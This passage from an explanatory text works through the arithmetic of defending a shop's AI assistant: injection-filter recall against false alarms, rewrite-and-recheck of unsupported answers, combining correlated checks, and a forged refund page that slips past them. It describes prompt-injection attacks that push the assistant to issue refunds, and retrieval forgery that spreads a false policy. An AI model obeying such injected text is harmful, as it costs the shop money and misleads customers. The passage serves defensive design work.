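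A filter that raised fewer false alarms might be a better choice even if it caught fewer attacks. With a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.2%, it would miss 20 attacks instead of 10 but raise only about 200 false alarms. *CourtGuard* reports a similar trade-off. The filter with fewer false alarms would suit an assistant that only answers questions. If the assistant can issue refunds, ten more missed attacks may do more harm than annoying 1,800 more customers.

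The shop could also let flagged requests continue in a restricted mode, with no tools and access only to trusted pages. Most of the 1,998 customers would still get an answer, and the attackers would have little to gain.

An injection that passes the filter may still fail. If the model follows one in 20, the ten missed attacks a day would lead to about one success every two days, compared with about five a day without a filter.

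The system rewrites answers that the fact check flags. If rewriting repairs 60% of the correctly flagged answers and spoils 5% of those flagged by mistake, it would repair 2,400 answers and spoil about 238. The number of unsupported answers would fall from 5,000 to about 2,838, made up of 1,000 that the check missed, 1,600 that rewriting failed to repair and the 238 that it spoiled.

Checking the rewritten answers again and withholding those that fail would stop many of the remaining errors. The table assumes the check works equally well the second time, which is optimistic because rewriting may remove the signs of error that the check detects without correcting the error.

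| After a flag | Unsupported answers sent | Sound answers sent | Requests declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the original | 5,000 | 95,000 | 0 |
| Rewrite and send | 2,838 | 97,162 | 0 |
| Rewrite, check again, decline failures | 1,368 | 96,816 | 1,816 |
| Decline at once | 1,000 | 90,250 | 8,750 |

The second check looks worthwhile. Compared with sending every rewrite, it stops 1,470 unsupported answers and withholds only 346 sound ones. Declining immediately stops another 368 unsupported answers but withholds more than 6,500 additional sound ones.

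These results depend on a fairly good checker. Let b be the share of unsupported answers, R the recall, F the false positive rate, r the share of correct flags that lead to a repair and s the share of false alarms that lead to a spoiled answer. Rewriting does more good than harm when

bRr > (1 − b)Fs

With the figures above, that is true if more than about 0.5% of answers are unsupported. HalluClean's approximate rates on question answering are 70% recall, 40% false positives and one repair for every three correct flags. At those rates, and if rewriting still spoiled 5% of false alarms, the shop would repair about 1,170 answers a day and spoil about 1,900, so rewriting would be worse than leaving every answer alone.

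### Adding another injection check

Ten injections get past the filter. Suppose the shop adds another check with a recall of 80%. If the two checks' misses are independent, the new one catches eight of the ten. If it catches only attacks that the filter had already caught, all ten still get through. Its recall is 80% in both cases, so the shop can't work out from recall alone how much the new check will help.

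The benefit of adding the new check depends on q, the share of the filter's misses that the check also misses. Of the 10 attacks that get past the filter, 10q also get past the check, which is 2 if q is 0.2 and all 10 if q is 1. To estimate q, the shop has to run the new check on many attacks that defeated the filter. If the check missed two out of ten, the 95% interval for q would run from about 6% to 51%. Testing several hundred such attacks would give a much narrower interval.

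The rule for combining the checks matters too. The next table assumes that the checks are independent and that the new one also has a 2% false positive rate.

| Rule | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 90 | 1,998 |
| Flag if either check does | 98 | 3,956 |
| Flag only if both do | 72 | 40 |

If the shop flags every request that either check flags, it catches eight more attacks but nearly doubles the false alarms. It could block a request when both checks flag it and use the restricted mode when only one does. That would turn away about 40 harmless customers instead of nearly 4,000.

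Two classifiers with similar training data are unlikely to be truly independent, and so are models that read the same documents, as TriShieldRAG's vote showed. A check that uses different information is more likely to catch what the filter misses. For example, a limit on refunds in the payment software works the same way whatever the attacker writes.

The calculation also treats attacks as if they were a random sample, whereas an attacker could send one successful message 100 times.

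Neither count would include Tuesday's forgery, because it can pass both the filter and a fact check against the retrieved pages. If 300 customers asked about refunds that day, the assistant could tell them all "60 days". Checking the figure against the shop's own table of refund periods could prevent those wrong answers, as long as the forger couldn't edit that table too.
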